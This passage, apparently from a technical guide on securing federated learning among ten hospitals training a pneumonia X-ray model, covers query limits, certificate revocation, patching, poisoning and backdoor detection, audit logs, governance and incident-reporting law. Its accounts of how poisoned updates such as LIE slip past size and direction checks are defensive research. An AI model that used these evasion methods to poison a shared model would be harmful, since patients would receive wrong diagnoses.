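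Output checks designed for statistics do not work for training, as another DataSHIELD rule shows. By default, a regression model may have at most 0.33 unknown parameters per record. For the 10,000 X-rays at one hospital, the limit would be 3,300 parameters. Image models usually have millions, so a federated network that applied this rule could not train the pneumonia model.

Human review has the same limitation. TRE Agent requires a person to check results before researchers receive them, and Avraam and colleagues recommend a manual check before publication as well as automatic ones. A reviewer can spot a small cell in a table within minutes, but nobody can spot a patient in 27 million numbers. The ten hospitals would also produce 500 updates in 50 rounds, so even if reviewing each round took only one working day, the reviews would add ten weeks.

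The ten hospitals should therefore treat the two kinds of job differently. For counts and tables, output checks can be strict and the approved functions can stay the same for years. For training, the node can check that an update has the right length and does not exceed the size cap, but neither check would detect a hidden X-ray. The hospitals have to rely instead on careful approval of the training code, along with differential privacy if they accept its effect on accuracy. The node should add the noise itself after the job has finished, since a malicious job could leave it out. FLARE supports this arrangement because, according to NVIDIA, a hospital's own privacy filters take precedence over the settings in a job.

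Query limits make long attacks harder. The method of Huth and colleagues needs more queries as the number of patients grows, and many more if the answers contain noise, so a limit of 50 a day would slow it considerably. A limit does not help in the HIV example, which needs only two queries. There, the node would have to compare each new query with earlier ones and refuse it if the patient groups they cover differ by fewer than, say, ten patients. This check would still miss some attacks, because three or more overlapping groups can isolate a patient even when no two of them do.

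The limit should apply to a whole project rather than to each account. Otherwise, one researcher can ask the first question and a colleague can ask the second. Two people from different projects could still split the questions this way, and software cannot reliably detect that they are in contact.

DataSHIELD's maintainers accept that thresholds have this weakness. After Huth and colleagues reported their attack, Avraam, Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Statement*, wrote that the thresholds aim to prevent disclosure in a single step, while guarding against attacks in several steps also requires access agreements and log analysis. They argued that the attack did not materially change the protection of studies with strong agreements. Their argument is reasonable for researchers who fear losing their jobs, but it does not cover an intruder with a stolen account. Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues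 (October 2026), in *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD*, still described log analysis as the way to detect such an attack. The DataSHIELD community is working on software that would block suspicious sequences of commands as they happen.

Strict limits also affect honest researchers, who ask many similar questions while correcting their code. *dsSynthetic* points out that code is harder to write and debug when analysts can't see the data. It proposes that researchers first test their code on synthetic data, which consists of invented records with statistical patterns similar to those in the real data. If the ten hospitals provide such records, test runs don't have to count towards the limit.

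### Separate identities that the network can revoke quickly

Every researcher, administrator and node needs a separate identity. If five people at one hospital share an account, the network cannot block one of them without blocking all five, and the logs cannot show which of them ran a query about a neighbour.

On platforms that rely on certificates, planners need to arrange a way to revoke them. In FLARE, a certificate contains the user's name, organisation and role, and can be valid for up to 360 days. The server doesn't need an up-to-date list of users (NVIDIA), so adding people is easier than removing them. A researcher who leaves after two months could otherwise hold a valid certificate for almost ten more. The ten hospitals could issue certificates for 30 days at a time, or keep a shared list of revoked identities that every node checks before it accepts a job. They should practise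 a revocation and measure how long it takes to reach all ten nodes.

Revocation also has to cover queued jobs, because a departed researcher's job may still be in the coordinator's store, ready to run later. Short-lived certificates can cause delays too, since a forgotten renewal can interrupt a study. No identity system stops a researcher in good standing from misusing the data, or an attacker from using a stolen password before anyone notices the theft.

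### Patching all ten hospitals

A flaw in the software that all ten hospitals run could compromise the whole system, although NVIDIA claims that no single point of compromise can do this because each hospital controls its own security. The claim may be true of access rules, which each hospital writes for itself.

Patching a whole network takes longer than patching one hospital. If each of ten hospitals independently has a 90% chance of installing an update within two weeks, the chance that all of them have done so is only 35%. The members need a common deadline, after which the coordinator should refuse connections from nodes with outdated software. Nodes should report their software versions automatically, but an intruder can falsify these reports, so hospitals also need to check their own machines.

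The deadline for fixing a flaw should depend on what the flaw allows in this network, because severity scores can be too low, as with the June flaw, or too high. In January 2024, a vantage6 flaw scored 9.8 because the default settings let administrators log in remotely with a password, but OSV's *PYSEC-2024-33* (2024) notes that there was no risk where the login service was not exposed. The deadlines below are suggestions for the ten hospitals.

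| What the flaw allows | Within 24 hours | Patch within |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without an account can obtain credentials or run code | Disconnect the affected service | 3 days |
| Someone with an ordinary account can run code | Stop accepting new jobs and pause training | 7 days |
| A harmful job or a compromised coordinator can get past a hospital's checks | Remove all images from the permitted list except those in current use | 14 days |
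| Any of these, and no patch exists | As above, and stop using the affected feature | Review every week |

Patching the FLARE dashboard would not have been enough on its own, because an intruder who had already downloaded credentials could have kept using them for up to 360 days after the upgrade. A network that had exposed its dashboard to the internet should also have replaced the credentials, unless it could establish that nobody had taken any.

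Patches also interrupt research. A one-week pause in round 20 delays training, but the ten hospitals lose no progress because they can continue from the last checkpoint. A larger upgrade, such as the move from version 4 to version 5 of vantage6, may require changes to approved code and therefore new approvals. The hospitals should first test such an upgrade on a node without patient data. A hospital that cannot patch by the deadline, for example because its IT department allows changes only once a month, should disconnect its node until it has installed the patch. The other nine can train without it for a few rounds.

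The August flaw had no patch when it became public. The hospitals could have stopped accepting new entries from the algorithm store, then compared the fingerprint of every image on their lists with the one its developer had submitted. This would have delayed new studies, but the pneumonia training, whose code the hospitals had already approved, could have continued once its image's fingerprint matched.

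## Detecting a bad update during training and testing the model before release

A node running approved code on patched software can still send a bad update, because an intruder has changed its labels or a new scanner makes its X-rays darker. Unlike most robust aggregation rules, monitoring can take into account each hospital's history and facts that updates don't contain, such as when a scanner was installed.

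### What to watch in each round

| Signal | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The length of each update, separately for each layer of the model | A reversed update has a normal length |
| Direction | The cosine between each update and the median of the others | A careful attacker can look typical |
| Effect on patients | The new shared model's accuracy on each hospital's validation set | A backdoor leaves it unchanged |
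| Training error | The error before and after local training | The node reports it, so an intruder can falsify it |
| Data | X-rays per scanner, average brightness, share labelled as pneumonia | The same |
| Software | Fingerprints of the training program and the platform | The same |
| Access | Logins from new places or at odd hours, bulk label changes | A stolen account may behave normally |

Tests of an update's length and direction catch different attacks. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, simulated 20 nodes, four of them malicious, that trained on images of bowel tissue. For each of the model's four layers, their rule compares an update with the median of a small group of updates. It rejects the update if at least two layers are more than 2.5 times as long as the median or less than a tenth as long, or if the update's cosine with the median direction is below −0.1. Only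 the length test reacted to random noise. The direction test did nearly all the detecting when updates were reversed, because reversing an update doesn't change its length.

The table gives the results when the nodes had different mixtures of patients. An update counts as excluded if the rule rejected it or had already suspended its sender.

| Attack | Bad updates excluded | Good updates excluded |
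|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93% | 0.3% |
| Reversed update | 91% | 0.0% |
| Fang | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Min-Max | 5% | 0.7% |
| LIE | 0% | 0.1% |
| Average | 39% | 1.1% |

The last three attacks aim to stay within the normal range. In the LIE attack (short for "a little is enough"), false updates had an average cosine of 0.69 with the median direction, compared with 0.23 for honest updates, so the attackers looked more typical than the honest nodes. The attackers had the unrealistic advantage of seeing every honest update, but accuracy was only slightly lower under LIE (76.7%) than without an attack (77.6%). None of the five attacks planted a backdoor, so planners can't use these figures to estimate how many backdoors such a rule would catch.

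An update's accuracy on other hospitals' patients measures harm more directly than its size and direction, but it is a poor reason to exclude a hospital automatically. Abed and colleagues compared their rule, which uses size and direction, with two that use accuracy on other nodes' data. Across the five attacks, the two accuracy rules caught more malicious nodes (12 of 20, compared with 8) but also excluded many more honest nodes at some point (25 and 42 of 80, compared with 4).

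The ten hospitals can instead use a drop in accuracy as a reason to investigate. Each hospital tests the new shared model on its validation set, a set of labelled X-rays kept out of training. If accuracy drops sharply at hospital 2, the coordinator can recompute the round without hospital 7's update and ask hospital 2 to test that version. Hospital 2 could subtract one version from the other to recover hospital 7's update, so the coordinator should send as few versions as possible.

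Training error is most useful for finding faults. In *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025), a study of dental X-rays, a participant with wrong labels or noisy images had a higher error than the others and learned more slowly. Excluding the participant with wrong labels improved the shared model slightly. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) concludes that reported errors are also enough to detect malicious behaviour, but its attacker manipulated the same reported errors that the detector uses. An intruder at hospital 7 could report an ordinary error while sending a poisoned update. Training error is still worth collecting, especially where secure aggregation hides the updates.

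### Telling an attack from a fault

*ASMR* (Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) tested whether one rule could find both attackers and honest hospitals with faulty data. Ten participants trained a model to recognise nine kinds of tissue in bowel cancer images. Some attacked by adding noise to their updates or reversing them. Others were honest but had images with simulated grease spots or stray blood cells. The rule scores each update by how much its direction differs from those of all the others. It then sorts the scores, finds the largest gap between neighbouring scores and excludes every update above it, so nobody has to guess the number of attackers in advance.

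With three bad participants, the rule caught every bad update when all three had the same problem, and 95.6% when the problems were mixed. It wrongly excluded at most 0.6% of good updates. When four participants with mixed problems each misbehaved in 75% of rounds, it caught 98% of bad updates and wrongly excluded 4% of good ones.

Hospitals will probably get worse results than the experiment did, because its participants all had similar data and the rule doesn't allow for rounds in which everyone is honest. Ten different scores always have a largest gap, so the rule always excludes at least one participant. In a network of ten honest hospitals, it would raise at least 50 false alarms in 50 rounds. The experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem, because even in the variable setting the chance of a round without a bad update was only 0.25⁴, or 0.4%.

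The rule also does not distinguish an attack from a fault. This matters little for the current round, since a bad update does harm whatever its cause. In the experiment, the faulty images lowered the unprotected model's accuracy by 50% to 60% and the noise attack lowered it by 20% to 30%, though Konstantin and colleagues chose the strength of both. The cause matters afterwards, because a technician can fix a dirty lens, but an intruder may also be stealing patient records.

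Somebody therefore has to look inside the hospital:

| Possible fault at hospital 7 | What the coordinator notices | What supports the innocent explanation | What points to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | Updates take a new direction and keep it | The date matches, and only images from that scanner differ | Images from the old scanners have changed too |
| Changed diagnosis code | The share labelled as pneumonia falls from 30% to 10% | All the wrong labels come from the new code | The wrong labels follow no code, or one account entered them |
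| Broken pipeline | Training error jumps | Staff find blank, duplicated or inverted images | The images are intact, but the update is still abnormal |

A good next step is to repeat the training. Hospital 7 runs the approved program on a clean machine, using the shared model from that round, the same X-rays and the same random settings. If the result differs from the update the coordinator received by more than rounding error, something other than the approved training produced that update. If the two match, the cause is probably in the X-rays or labels, and staff can compare these with an earlier copy. A match does not clear the hospital, because false labels would produce the same bad update twice. This check works only if the node saves, in every round, its random settings and a list of the X-rays it used.

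Reviewers should record a fault only when they have found its cause, because an intruder who knows about a scanner installation can start an attack on the same day.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad updates and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If $b$ of the 500 updates in 50 rounds are bad, the share of alarms that are right is about

$$\frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.01\,(500-b)}$$

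| Situation | Bad updates | Correct alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| One bad update | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 14% |
| One hospital is bad in every round | 50 | 40 | 4.5 | 90% |

The average rates in Abed and colleagues' simulation were 39% and 1.1%, which would make the last two shares about 7% and 80%. Almost every alarm would be false against an attack like LIE.

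A single alarm is weak evidence of a bad update. An honest hospital has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 rounds of training, so a network that suspended hospitals at the first alarm would, on average, suspend four of every ten honest members.

Repeated alarms are much stronger evidence than a single alarm. Suppose the network suspends a hospital after three alarms within five rounds. A hospital that sends only bad updates has a 94% chance of being suspended in its first five rounds. If false alarms are independent, the chance that any of ten honest hospitals is ever suspended is below 0.5%.

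Repeated alarms about the same hospital often aren't independent, because a detector that flags a hospital for its unusual patients or new scanner will probably flag it again in the next round. Three alarms in five rounds mean that something at the hospital is persistently different, but they don't establish that anyone is attacking.

### Reviewing alarms and suspending a hospital

A model replacement attack can succeed in one round, so the coordinator cannot wait for a third alarm before acting. It should exclude every flagged update from the average and continue the round with the other nine. If the alarm was false, the network has lost one update out of 500, and the same X-rays can contribute to the model in the next round.

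About five false alarms in 50 rounds are few enough for people to review each one. Each review needs somebody at the flagged hospital, who can open the records and knows about the new scanner. It also needs somebody from another institution who can analyse the update, because the person at the hospital may be the insider or may be using a machine that an intruder controls. The coordinator's staff cannot review the alarms alone because they have no access to the X-rays.

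For the ten hospitals, the thresholds could look like this:

| Evidence | Action |
|---|---|
| One alarm | Leave out the update and review it; the hospital stays in |
| One alarm and an unexplained login, bulk label change or failed repeat of the training | Suspend the hospital until the review ends |
| Three alarms in five rounds | Suspend the hospital until somebody finds the cause |
| Two different signed updates from one hospital for the same round | Suspend the hospital and replace its credentials |

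Abed and colleagues also match the penalty to the evidence. A node with statistically abnormal updates is excluded for 5 rounds the first time, then 10, 20 and 40. Permanent removal is only for breaches that can be proven from the records, such as submitting an exact copy of another node's update. Permanent removal is too harsh for hospitals, because an intruder with hospital 7's key could commit such a breach in its name.

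Suspending honest hospitals also weakens the other defences. If two of the ten are suspended, Krum can withstand two attackers instead of three. In one of Abed and colleagues' tests, the network removed six dishonest judges but also suspended four honest nodes. That left four attackers among ten active nodes, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

### Tests before release

A test can rule out only error rates that are large compared with the number of cases. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

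$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Cases without an error | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that recognised all ten children with pneumonia in the earlier test set could still miss up to a quarter of such children. Results by hospital and patient group should therefore give an upper limit on the error rate next to the error count.

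The network's own records don't contain enough independent cases to test the model on children. Hospital 7 holds 400 of the 500 X-rays that show a child with pneumonia, so if the planners reserved 300 for testing, at least 200 would come from there. Most of these test cases would then come from the hospital that could do the most damage to the model's results for children.

The network needs a test set that no member controls. An outside institution could hold the test X-rays, run the model and send every member a signed result with a cryptographic hash of the model file it tested. Its patients may differ from the members' patients, so each hospital should also test the model on its own patients' X-rays. If a hospital reports excellent results for children and the outside institution does not, the network has to explain the difference before releasing the model.

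To find backdoors, testers look for small changes to an image that flip the model's answer. They can add marks, text or the outline of a device to X-rays that show pneumonia and count how often the answer becomes "healthy". They can also use software to find the smallest change that has this effect on nearly all images, and a tiny patch that does so is suspicious. For triggers that occur naturally in X-rays, testers need real cases, such as 300 patients with both pneumonia and a pacemaker.

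Testers can't try every trigger. A black-and-white mark of five by five pixels has 2²⁵ possible patterns and almost a million possible positions on an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which makes about 33 trillion combinations. Software searches are faster, but they look for a particular kind of trigger and can miss one that is large, faint or spread over the image.

Ordinary test cases are unlikely to reveal a trigger by chance. If one patient in 1,000 has the trigger feature, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no such patient. The 1% limit from the formula applies only to patients like those in the sample, and the sample will not contain an attacker's private mark.

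Comparing the final model with earlier checkpoints can expose a late replacement of the model. Testers should compare individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the models from rounds 49 and 50 each miss 40 of 1,000 pneumonia cases. The models are probably much alike if 38 of the missed cases are the same. If only five are, the model has changed a great deal late in training, when it should barely change, even though it misses the same number of cases. A slow attack spread over all 50 rounds causes no such sudden change, so this comparison can miss it.

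The last test is a period of silent use, in which the model reads new X-rays but clinicians don't see its output. Staff compare the output with the radiologists' reports. This also tests the connections between scanner, archive and model, which a stored test set bypasses. If a hospital takes 50 chest X-rays a day and 5% show pneumonia, it needs 120 days to collect 300 cases. The ten hospitals together need 12 days, but that is only enough to measure the model's performance across all of them, not at each one. Silent use will not reveal an artificial trigger if the attacker waits until the period ends to use it.

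### Keeping evidence that others can check

A backdoor may thus be discovered only after release, and investigators will then depend on what the network saved. Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, write that any meaningful response to poisoning needs independently verifiable evidence of who acted, what changed and when.

Each hospital should sign its update together with the round number and the fingerprint of the model it started from. The round number prevents anyone from reusing an old update. A valid signature proves only that the signer had the hospital's key, not that the hospital's staff sent the update or that it was produced honestly.

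The network should also keep the updates and checkpoints themselves. Balla and Lalis (2026), in *AuditFL*, give the number of files for $N$ participants and $R$ rounds as

$$1 + R\,(N+1)$$

For the ten hospitals, this is 1 + 50 × 11 = 551 files. If the model were as large as the MRI-to-CT model, they would take up about 60 gigabytes, which would cost little to store. An auditor could use them to repeat the averaging in any round and check that the result has the published fingerprint. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes a method that starts from one misclassified case and uses saved models and updates to calculate how much each participant contributed to the error. The method needs only some of the rounds, but a network that doesn't save every round might miss the one in which the attack took place.

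Stored updates can reveal patient data, so this archive is a target for attackers. The coordinator could encrypt the updates, split the key between two hospitals, and set a fixed date for deletion. Letting each hospital keep its own updates would be more private, but an intruder at hospital 7 could then delete the evidence.

A tamper-evident log shows whether anyone has changed the record of training and testing. In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so a change to round 20 alters every later fingerprint. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses a tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until one remains for the whole log. The coordinator can then prove that an update is among 500 entries by showing only nine other fingerprints.

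Neither structure stops a coordinator who controls the whole log from changing round 20 and recalculating everything after it. To detect the change, someone else must have kept the original fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises the same problem with Amazon's log service, whose integrity checks rely on Amazon and so fail when Amazon is a party to a dispute. The coordinator should therefore send the log's latest fingerprint to all ten hospitals after each round. Each hospital checks that the log contains its own update, then signs the fingerprint and keeps a copy.

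Members can also ask for evidence about the coordinator's software. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a system for training on people's devices that publishes in advance which programs the server may run on their data. Outside auditors can check that list without owning a participating device. If the updates go through an enclave, the hardware can also sign a statement of who contributed data and how the training ran, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes for pooled data. Neither the published list nor the signed statement would reveal an intruder's false labels.

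### Whether a shared ledger adds anything to signed logs

A blockchain is the best-known kind of shared ledger, a log that several independent computers maintain together. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, argues that ordinary tamper-evident logs depend on an operator who could delay or omit entries. According to the paper, a blockchain is strictly necessary if a powerful insider controls all the central infrastructure.

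This argument is weaker for hospitals because no insider at the coordinator controls the computers of all ten members. Hospital 7 knows what it sent, so if its update is missing from the log, it can notice in the same round and produce its own signed copy.

Some of the 2026 proposals use a ledger for things that signatures already provide. *iGRAIL* (2026) checks that an update is authorised, unaltered, recent and from the stated sender. A signature with a round number and a list of current members covers all four. Alruwaili and Moulahi record fingerprints and trust scores on two ledgers, but only the coordinator's server may write to them. A compromised coordinator could therefore make a false entry permanent. Balla and Lalis designed their ledger for networks that anyone may join, with deposits to deter abuse. They acknowledge that it makes a dishonest coordinator detectable but does not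 prove that the averaging was correct. Auditors can repeat the averaging just as well from a signed log and the saved files.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) compares a blockchain ledger with ordinary certificates for controlling who can join. The ledger kept every unregistered participant out of a simulated network of ten hospitals, but the paper notes that certificates would do this equally well at negligible cost. The ledger's fees came to about $28 a round on the main Ethereum network, or $1,400 for 50 rounds, and about $0.14 a round on a cheaper network built on top of it, or $7 for 50 rounds. The ledger lets members check who was admitted without trusting an operator, and lets several coordinators share one record. The paper concludes that certificates are simpler and cheaper where the members accept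 one trusted operator.

The ledger did not protect against attacks by a registered hospital. When the largest hospital reversed its labels, the average AUC for predicting deaths fell from 0.872 to 0.746. Combining the hospitals' updates by median instead of average, which does not require a ledger, raised the AUC to 0.894. Ledger records can also miss members who contribute nothing. In Abed and colleagues' tests, the ledger exposed all four nodes that sent exact copies of other nodes' updates, but none of the four that altered their copies slightly.

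A signed log would give the ten hospitals almost everything a ledger would, provided every member checks and keeps the log's fingerprint. A ledger becomes worth considering if the members cannot agree on a coordinator or want several. They would then have to run and patch another piece of shared software, or use a public ledger, which could show indefinitely when each hospital took part.

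## Agreeing in advance who may act and who must be told

Suppose an alarm flags hospital 7's update at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and the node's records show a login that nobody can explain. Under the alarm thresholds, the network should suspend the hospital, but somebody needs the authority to do it. The ten hospitals should agree on who has that authority before the first round of training, because once an incident has begun, each hospital knows which rule would suit its own interests.

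### What to put in the contracts

In its governance guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council asks hospitals that develop a model together to sign a formal agreement. The agreement should cover each party's duties for its data, ownership of the model, liability if the model fails, the right to leave, and responsibility for regulatory compliance. This list does not include the power to stop training, so the ten hospitals have to add it.

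The guide also lists terms for contracts with AI suppliers. Most of them suit a consortium if both the members and the supplier accept them. The periods below are suggestions.

| Term in the council's list | Clause for the ten hospitals |
|---|---|
| Notice of updates | The supplier announces a platform release 14 days ahead, or immediately if it fixes a security flaw |
| Notice of incidents | The supplier, the coordinator and every member tell all the others within four hours of suspecting a break-in that could affect a node or the model |
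| Access to logs | Named investigators can see a member's technical logs within 24 hours |
| Audit support | A hospital under review provides somebody who can open its records within one working day |
| Return or destruction of data | The coordinator deletes a departing hospital's stored updates on the usual date, but not during an investigation |

Without the exception in the last row, hospital 7 could leave the network after an incident and demand that the coordinator delete the evidence.

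The supplier should also name its subcontractors and state which can reach the nodes. Hospitals often can't see who is behind an AI product, which complicates a joint response to a breach or model failure, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026).

The right to leave is harder to define in federated learning than in a shared database. If hospital 4 leaves after round 30, its X-rays never left the hospital, but the model still reflects its 30 updates. The only certain way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without that hospital. The agreement should state whether a departing member can demand retraining and, if so, who pays.

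The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Q1 2026 Report* (2026) lists two other documents that planners can borrow from. The model contract language for the cybersecurity of medical technology, in its second version from 2025, is a sensible starting point for the contract with the platform supplier. Each hospital can use the Coordinated Healthcare Incident Response Plan from 2023 for its own response. Neither document was designed to settle what hospital 3 may do to hospital 7, so the ten hospitals could add the same page to each hospital's response plan, listing the consortium's contacts and powers. Staff on duty at night would then find it in the document they already use.

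### Who may suspend a hospital or stop training

| Who can act | Speed | Risk of abuse or error |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator alone | Minutes | An intruder or a biased coordinator can remove honest hospitals |
| A committee of all ten hospitals | Hours to weeks | Members can protect a partner or punish a rival |
| Each hospital, for its own node only | Minutes | A hospital can disconnect to hide evidence, and the other nine remain exposed |

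A committee is too slow for the first decision. The council's guide recommends monthly meetings for an AI governance committee, with extra meetings for urgent matters. If the network trains one round a day, 30 rounds pass between regular meetings. An emergency vote may not help much, because if each of the ten representatives has a 30% chance of answering within an hour on a Sunday night, the chance of reaching at least six is about 5%. If three people are on call and each answers 90% of the time, the chance of reaching at least two is 97%.

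A coordinator can act within minutes, but giving it unlimited power to suspend members would undermine the defences against poisoning. Suppose two of ten hospitals are compromised, and an intruder who controls the coordinator suspends four honest ones. The attackers' share of influence rises from 20% to 33%, and with six hospitals left, Krum can withstand only one attacker.

The right to disconnect is the best protection against a bad coordinator, because a hospital can use it without first persuading anyone. But disconnecting does nothing about a poisoned model that other hospitals already have.

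The three arrangements work better together, with each power limited to the decisions it suits:

| Action | Who may act without a vote | Evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a hospital | The coordinator's duty officer, for at most two hospitals at a time | The agreed alarm thresholds | The suspension ends after 72 hours unless the on-call panel extends it, for up to 14 days |
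| Stop all training | The duty officer, or the security leads of any two hospitals | Signs of an intruder at the coordinator, or a serious flaw in the platform | Training resumes only when the panel agrees |
| Suspend the coordinator | The security leads of any three hospitals | Hospitals received different models, or the signed log doesn't match their copies | A deputy named in advance takes over, and all members vote within seven days |
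| Warn clinicians about the model | The consortium's clinical safety lead | A credible report that the model misreads some patients | The warning stands until the lead withdraws it |
| Disconnect a node | The hospital that owns it | None | The hospital tells the others within an hour and keeps its logs |

The panel is the three people on call, each from a different hospital, and two of them must agree. Nobody decides about their own hospital. A suspended hospital should receive the evidence at once and be able to appeal to the other nine, who decide by majority within 14 days. If the coordinator is also a member, as Roche was in the pathology network, it should have no vote on its own suspension.

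Suspending the coordinator takes three hospitals because the threat model allows for two compromised ones. With three, at least one honest hospital must agree. Two hospitals are enough to stop training, since a pause causes delay but loses no progress. A hospital's suspension ends by default because the coordinator could otherwise exclude it indefinitely by never reviewing the case. A general stop stays in force by default, so that training cannot restart merely because nobody responded.

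A hospital suspended from training must continue to receive safety warnings, because its clinicians may still be using the model. The clinical safety lead should send each warning to a named clinician at every hospital. That clinician should pass it to the radiologists on duty and decide whether to switch off the model at their hospital. The council's guide supports this division because it requires clinicians to have real authority, not just an advisory role, in any AI governance decision that affects care.

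### Who pays for retraining, and who may read the logs

Suppose an intruder broke into hospital 7's systems in round 21 and the network discovers this after round 50. The network has to go back to the checkpoint from round 20 and repeat 30 rounds. At an illustrative €2,000 per round for computing and staff time, this would cost €60,000.

Making hospital 7 pay the whole bill gives hospitals a strong reason to keep quiet about intruders, even though it seems fair. Splitting the bill equally, at €6,000 each, removes most of that reason, but it also means a hospital pays little for staying silent. A better rule is for all the hospitals to share the cost of damage done before the affected hospital knew, and for that hospital to pay for any training rounds it then let pass without reporting the intruder.

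If hospital 7 learns of the intruder after round 40 and reports it immediately, the network repeats 20 rounds and each hospital pays €4,000. If it waits until round 50, it pays its €4,000 plus €20,000 for the ten extra rounds, and the other nine hospitals still pay €4,000 each. The agreement can add a charge for a hospital that broke a specific security duty, such as meeting the patching deadline. The members should settle compensation for harmed patients separately with their insurers before the model reaches a clinic.

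Investigators need hospital 7's logs, but logs can contain the names of patients and staff, and another hospital may be a competitor. The agreement could divide them by sensitivity:

- All members can always see the signed record of updates and model fingerprints.
- Two named investigators from other hospitals can see the node's logins, software versions and jobs once an alarm has led to a suspension.
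- Only hospital 7's own staff open patient records and the logs of who viewed them. They run searches that the investigators write, with an investigator watching, and remove patients' names from the results.

The last arrangement is slower and relies on hospital 7's staff, one of whom may be the attacker. If the hospital's security team is under suspicion, an outside forensic firm contracted before any incident could do the searches.

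### Reporting duties in December 2026

The table shows the main reporting duties as of early December 2026, along with two US rules that are not yet in force. US states and EU countries can add duties of their own. HIPAA is the US law on the privacy and security of health information, and HHS is the US health department. GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and NIS2 is its directive on cybersecurity in essential services, including health care.

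| Duty | Who reports to whom | When the clock starts, and the limit | Poisoned model, no leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA breach notification | The hospital tells patients and HHS, and also the media if the breach involves more than 500 residents of a state | On discovery: 60 days at most. For fewer than 500 patients, HHS must hear within 60 days of the end of the year | Not by itself. If an intruder opened X-rays, the law presumes a breach unless the hospital shows a low probability of compromise |
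| New HIPAA Security Rule | Not in force | None yet | No |
| US critical-infrastructure reporting (CIRCIA) | Not in force. Covered organisations will report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | On reasonable belief that an incident occurred: 72 hours. After a ransom payment: 24 hours | Unknown until the final rule appears |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The hospital tells its data protection authority, and also patients if the risk to them is high | On becoming aware: 72 hours | Possibly. Altered patient data count as a breach, but the hospital need not report one that is unlikely to put people at risk |
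| NIS2, Article 23 | The hospital tells the national cybersecurity authority or response team | On becoming aware of a significant incident: 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a notification, then a month for a final report | Yes, if it could cause considerable harm or severe disruption |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system tells the national authority | On becoming aware: usually 15 days at most, or 10 after a death | Probably not yet, because of the postponements |
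| EU medical-device rules | The manufacturer tells the national authority | On becoming aware: 15 days, 10 after a death or unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious public health threat | Yes, if the model is on the market as a device and its failure might have caused serious harm |
| US medical-device rules | The manufacturer tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals report deaths to both and serious injuries to the manufacturer | On becoming aware: 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days for urgent dangers; 10 working days for hospitals | Yes for the manufacturer, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |

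Several rows of the table could change soon. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that it was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The law firm Wiley said in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft was not public and that such reviews have often taken only a few weeks. The US hospitals should therefore prepare for the 72-hour reporting deadline now, even though they don't yet know exactly which hospitals or incidents the rule will cover. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, looked for hints about the final rule in public meetings that CISA held in June.

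HHS has moved its projected date for finishing a stricter HIPAA Security Rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), which cautions that such dates are not firm. The proposed rule would add detailed requirements for incident response and recovery plans. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that the existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime.

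In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting a breach from 72 to 96 hours and requiring a report only when the breach is likely to cause a high risk (Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*). The EU's data protection bodies supported both changes in February 2026 (Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*). A plan that uses the current 72-hour deadline and lower reporting threshold would satisfy either version. The proposal would also create a single entry point for reports, because companies currently have to report the same incident separately under several laws (European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*).

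The AI Act row is the least certain. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and took effect on 27 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, it postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A model that reads X-rays would normally belong to the second group, as a medical device. The amended *Article 113* does not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, which requires incident reporting. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed, so the duty probably doesn't apply to any system yet. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, also counted incident reporting among the delayed rules. Even after 2028, Article 73 will cover medical devices only where an incident breaches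 duties that protect fundamental rights, and the device rules will continue to cover harm to patients.

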